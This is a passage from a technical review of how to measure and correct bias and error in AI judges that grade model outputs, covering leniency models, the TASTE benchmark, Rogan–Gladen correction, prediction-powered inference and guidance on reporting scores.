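Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, applies a similar idea to numeric ratings. The method estimates two properties of each judge from the ratings alone: its reliability α and a series of thresholds β. The probability that a judge gives an answer of quality t a rating of at least k is

σ(α·t − βk),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lenient judge has low thresholds, so even mediocre answers reach a high rating. On three benchmarks, the resulting scores matched human rankings better than a plain average of the ratings did. The gains were small, with the rank correlation rising from 0.543 to 0.568 on news summaries and from 0.434 to 0.439 on translations.

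AGORA assumes that the judges' ratings are independent once the quality of the answer is fixed, so it does not model shared errors. Its thresholds, like the judge term in GIM, measure leniency only relative to the rest of the panel, and Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias all the judges share.

### Why more verdicts do not help

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a limit of this kind for judges that choose the better of two answers. Such judges often prefer longer or more elaborate answers. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose the more elaborate answer every time in pairs with equal content. A common remedy is to fit a model in which an answer's appeal to the judge is

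quality + c·x,

where x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, and c is the strength of the judge's bias. The tester then subtracts the bias.

We can't determine c, the judge's bonus for elaborate answers, from the comparisons alone. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c in the range tested fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Any estimate of c therefore depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones. The correction improved the ranking when that assumption was true and made it worse when longer answers tended to be better.

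The bias was much stronger in cheap judges. Among 15 models, five cheap judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, found a share of the five best answers that was 20 to 32 percentage points higher with the correction. The correction made no difference for leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8. It was appropriate here because the researchers had constructed the answers so that elaboration was unrelated to quality.

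Xu and colleagues describe two ways around the limit, both of which use outside knowledge. The tester can write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Any preference between the two must then come from bias or their order, and the data determine c. The tester can also collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, but even with 40 it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

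The proof covers pairwise preferences, not pass-or-fail marking, but a panel whose judges share the same leniency has the same problem. Its verdicts fit many combinations of leniency and true score, and only answers of known quality can narrow them down. Altered answers serve the same purpose as the plain and elaborate versions, because the tester knows in advance how the two should differ.

### When the best judges are near chance

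For some work, even the best judges barely do better than guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

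In August 2026, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though they are among the strongest models at other tasks. Another researcher was estimated to agree 77% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the ranking of the models is unreliable.

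Agreement between weak judges is almost useless as evidence. Two judges that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If two models agree much more often than that, they are probably responding to something other than the quality researchers see.

Baig and colleagues identified one such influence. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were given the same rubric as the researchers, which said not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, well below chance. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

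Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it was the only one of five models to improve both when comparing proposals and when scoring them singly. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the human nor the AI judges had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used little text and had no web search. Both might do better with more time and resources.

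The human preferences are not a firm standard either, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. The 77% figure applies to pairs selected because one researcher saw a clear difference, so a typical pair would be harder for both people and models.

A judge this weak would also hide real progress. Suppose a new model's proposals are better than its predecessor's in 70% of pairs. A judge that is right 60% of the time, whichever proposal is better, would prefer the new model's proposal in only 54% of pairs.

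Anchors are of limited help with this kind of work. A tester could delete the control condition from a sound proposal and check that the judge prefers the original, but a judge that spots the deletion may still be unable to tell which of two sound proposals is worth a year's work. To test that, researchers would have to carry out some proposals the judge rejects and some it prefers, and compare the results.

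## Correcting a score with trusted labels and reporting it

A tester with trusted labels for a small sample of the candidate's answers can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the score. Unlike a comparison between judges, this can reveal leniency that every available judge shares. But the corrected score is much less precise than the raw one, and it can be badly wrong if the labeled answers came from a different candidate.

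### Where trusted labels come from

Experts with enough time can often mark a small sample reliably even when no AI judge can. The researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and more time is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists.

Programs can label some kinds of work, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known result. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so nobody has to follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. As with anchor answers, the items that can be checked this way may also be the easiest to judge.

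Whatever the source of the labels, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the candidate's answers.
2. Label each answer as right or wrong without looking at the judge's verdict, and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Compare the labels with the verdicts to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Correct the score.
5. Calculate the uncertainty, including the part that comes from having few labels.

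The answers with both labels and verdicts form the *calibration set*. They need to be a random sample because the methods below treat them as typical of the rest. To save labels, *Metric Match* instead draws 20 random subsets and sends experts the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Compared with a single random subset, this reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by about a third. But Unell and colleagues were estimating how closely a judge's marks track human marks, not a candidate's score, and choosing a subset this way no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate.

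### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to AI judges, it is the formula that turned the anchor-answer results into a true score, usually written as

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is J. For the judge in the running example, a reported score of 56% becomes (0.56 − 0.30)/0.65, or 40%.

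Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges and give a confidence interval for it. Suppose the judge has marked n answers, and the calibration set contains m0 wrong answers and m1 right ones. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J.

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels each for right and wrong answers, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true score is probably between 30% and 50%. The usual margin for the raw score of 56% is only 3 points, but it reflects only the chance in sampling questions. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated the usual way almost never contained the true score unless it was near the break-even point, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

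In this example, the labelled wrong answers account for 70% of the variance in the corrected score, the 1,000 verdicts for 23%, and the labelled right answers for 7%. Running the judge on an unlimited number of further answers would therefore only reduce the margin from 9.9 to 8.7 points. Adding more labelled wrong answers helps more, and a tester can do this when drawing from a stock of answers that already have labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. Their rule would assign about 132 of the 200 labels here to wrong answers, for a margin of 9.2 points.

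The formula fails if the judge makes no mistakes on a small calibration set, because the estimated error rates are then exactly zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group before calculating the interval. In the running example, this changes the interval only slightly, to 29–49%.

### Judges with low discrimination

The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the measurements. In the running example, a reported score that is one point too high by chance makes the corrected score 1.5 points too high. If the judge passed 75% of wrong answers instead of 30%, J would be 0.20 and the same chance error would move the corrected score by 5 points. With the same number of labels, the margin would be about 29 points either way, so readers would learn little about the candidate from the corrected score.

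Some real judges are worse than that. Fiedler corrected Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's biology answers, for which J was 0.09. The 95% interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have done no better than chance. The interval for the corrected score covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the score without estimating the two error rates separately. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's score on the other answers. If 40% of the labelled answers are right but the judge passes 56%, its average error is +16 points, and a score of 56% on the other answers becomes 40%.

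A random sample of labelled answers will usually be slightly better or worse than the rest. Suppose a tester labels 200 answers and has only verdicts for another 1,000. Of the labelled answers, 43% are right and the judge passes 60%, but it passes only 56% of the others. The labelled answers were probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be below 43%. All the usual methods can be written as

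estimate = y + λ(p − pc),

where y is the share of labelled answers that are right, pc is the share of them that the judge passes, and p is the share of the other answers that it passes. The methods differ only in λ, the weight they give to the 4-point difference between pc and p. The table shows the estimate from each method for this sample, and its typical margin of error for the judge in the running example.

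| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Typical 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, ignoring the judge | 0 | 43% | ±6.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.53 | 41% | ±5.5 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 39% | ±6.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J, about 1.6 | 37% | ±9.4 |

The tuned version sets the weight to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is nearly useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. Rogan–Gladen's weight instead grows as J falls, and in this example its estimate is less precise than one from the labels alone.

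Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a large random sample, plain prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the tuned version is at least as precise as either. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 40 to 50 votes per comparison as trusted labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the plain version and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. But the standard formula gives a width of about 25 points for the labels alone, so with judges this poor and so few labels, the verdicts didn't improve precision even under the best method.

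Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of labels used alone. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must judge more than about 85% of both right and wrong answers correctly for the correction to help. At 90%, it helps only if the true score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

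Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and those being scored. Suppose the labels come from an older candidate that is right 20% of the time. The judge would report 43%, an average error of 23 points. Subtracting 23 points from the new candidate's 56% gives 33%, but the true score is 40%. Rogan–Gladen would give 40%, provided the judge passes the same share of right answers for both candidates and the same share of wrong answers for both.

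### Error rates from another candidate

That condition often fails, and correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In the earlier example, both model versions were right on 20% of questions, but the old one scored 43% and the new one 55% because the new one's wrong answers were more convincing. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the old version gives 20% and 38%. The false gain grows from 12 points to 18 because the correction divides the difference by J.

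Fiedler found an even larger error in real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions, but Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead.

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
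| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put the weaker model 33 points ahead, with high confidence. Using separate error rates for each model avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model, but its entire interval was above the true lead.

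Fiedler recommends estimating J for each candidate and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can expose a bad correction but can't prove that a correction is safe. On mathematics questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

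The problem is worse for agents that carry out long tasks, because they can differ in how long they work, which tools they use and how they fail. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of the successful attempts among the longest. An agent with longer attempts would therefore look worse than it is, even after its score was corrected using the judge's error rates on an agent with shorter ones. Length may not be the cause, since longer attempts could differ in other ways.

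Ameur and colleagues measured how wrong corrected scores can be in a partly simulated comparison of four agents. When the correction used the same pair of judge error rates for every agent, scores were off by up to 24.5 points, and the agents were never ranked correctly in 250 trials. Using separate error rates for 48 kinds of attempt still left an average error of 19 points with 600 labels and 8 points with 4,800, because many kinds of attempt had too few labels. Their own method, which used labels for a random 12% of each agent's attempts, reduced the average error to about 2 points. It is a more general form of prediction-powered inference that can use a different chance of labelling for each kind of attempt.

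They also warn against checking the result after each new label and stopping once it looks decisive. In their simulations, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score at every check in only 54% of runs. A tester should choose the number of labels in advance or use a wider interval designed for repeated checks.

### Too few wrong answers

A calibration set can contain plenty of labels but too few wrong answers to measure the wrong-pass rate. If a candidate is right 95% of the time, 100 random labels will include only about five wrong answers. The imprecise estimate does little harm for that candidate, because the judge has few wrong answers to pass. Reusing those labels for a harder benchmark, where more answers are wrong, would be a serious mistake.

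Suppose the calibration set has 20 wrong answers and the judge fails all of them. Its wrong-pass rate could still be as high as 14%. If it passes 95% of right answers and reports a score of 15% on the hard benchmark, the true score could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Twenty wrong answers are therefore too few to show that the candidate can do any of the work, even if the judge fails them all. If the judge had failed all of 300 wrong answers, the true score would be between about 15% and 16%.

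### Bounds and richer models

Even rough limits on a judge's error rates narrow the range of possible true scores, as the anchor-answer example showed. *Constrained maximum likelihood* combines such limits with trusted labels. Maximum likelihood finds the true score and two error rates that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With many labels, this is as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference, but with few it can produce implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts each error rate to a range calculated from the same trusted labels, so the method still needs labels.

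They tested the method on estimates of how often models misclassify toxic comments or produce unsafe text. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. Grouping the answers by how confident the judge was and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, a range that excludes the true error rate biases the score, and if the range is fixed, collecting more data doesn't remove that bias.

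For work marked on a scale, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a framework that estimates leniency and quality together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each mark as the result of an underlying score,

φ = β0 + β1·(marker) + β2·(candidate),

and estimate a set of thresholds that convert φ into marks from 1 to 10. The marker term measures how lenient each human or AI marker is, and the candidate term measures quality. This resembles the judge term in GIM, but here human experts mark some of the same answers, so the model measures leniency relative to people instead of relative to other judges. Further terms can show whether a judge favours particular candidates or longer answers.

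The framework can also separate consistent leniency or strictness from random disagreement. In one example, human and AI markers seemed to disagree badly, mostly because the humans consistently gave higher marks. Agreement rose substantially once the model removed those differences. All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but are not evidence of how real judges behave.

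Trusted labels can also make weak judges useful on a panel. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) used labels to learn how much to trust each judge when estimating the probability that one answer was better than another. On four benchmarks, keeping every judge generally gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate few. A reliably wrong judge is informative once the tester knows to reverse its verdicts, and disagreement among weak judges can identify difficult items. Li evaluated probability estimates for individual comparisons, so the result may not apply to a candidate's average score.

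### How many labels a judge can save

The judge in the running example makes 200 trusted labels about as useful as 300 would be without it. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half if its verdicts are correct no more often than the candidate's answers are. This limit applies to any unbiased method, however many verdicts the judge gives.

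In their setting, each answer is either right or wrong, and the tester has trusted labels for a random sample and unlimited verdicts from the judge. They first show that the verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Tuned prediction-powered inference reaches this limit, so no cleverer unbiased correction can do better. They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, which gives a factor of at most two.

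To see why such a judge can't help much, suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 questions right. A judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time but provide no information. The most useful judge with that accuracy fails all 10 wrong answers, but it also fails 10 right ones. The tester knows that the 80 passed answers are right, but each of the 20 failed answers is as likely to be right as wrong. Only labels can show how many of those 20 are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels used with the judge are as informative as 180 labels alone.

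The same reasoning applies to hard benchmarks, with "right" and "wrong" swapped. If 90% of the candidate's answers are wrong, a judge that fails everything is 90% accurate. Another judge can save more than half the labels only if it is more than 90% accurate. High agreement with experts on a hard benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a judge can replace them.

The measured savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. The factor was above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and was often well below two. Letting a judge report a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor, but it remained below two when the candidate was stronger than the judge. In earlier work that they cite, judges rarely increased the value of the labels by more than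 50%.

A tester can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge with a reference answer may be far more accurate than the candidate, in which case the theorem does not apply. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the saving is limited to a factor of four. The theorem also assumes that the tester chooses answers to label at random. Labelling separate samples from different kinds of question can help somewhat, but for leading models the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

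The theorem also doesn't apply if the tester drops the requirement for an unbiased estimate. Constrained maximum likelihood and reusing error rates from another candidate both do this. They need fewer labels only because they replace some of them with an assumption, and the result may be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

### What to report

A published score should come with enough detail to show how much of it depends on the judge. The table shows what a report on the running example could contain, with 200 labelled answers and another 1,000 that only the judge has marked.

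| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version and reasoning effort |
| Instructions | Full prompt, rubric and any reference answers |
| Trusted labels | 200 random answers from this candidate, marked by experts who did not see the verdicts |
| Wrong answers passed | 36 of 120, or 30% (95% interval 23% to 39%) |
| Right answers failed | 4 of 80, or 5% (95% interval 2% to 12%) |
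| Raw score | 56% |
| Corrected score | 40% ± 5.5 points, by tuned prediction-powered inference |
| Previous model, marked again by the same judge | Raw 43%; corrected 20% ± 4.9 points, using 200 labels of its own |

Readers need both error rates because overall agreement with experts, which is 80% here, doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict. They also need the raw score so they can apply a different correction or compare the result with other scores from the same judge. Under Fiedler's checklist, the report should also name the correction method, state whether candidates share a calibration set and explain which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.

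The same judge has marked the previous model again, so the report can also give the corrected gain of 20 points, with a margin of about 7. If experts can label only one model's answers, the report should give the raw gain under the same judge, with a warning that the judge's error rates may differ between the two models. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models would make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

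If the labels show that J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. When there are no trusted labels, the report can still describe the raw figure as the share of answers that a named judge passed under a published prompt, but it should not call that figure the candidate's accuracy.
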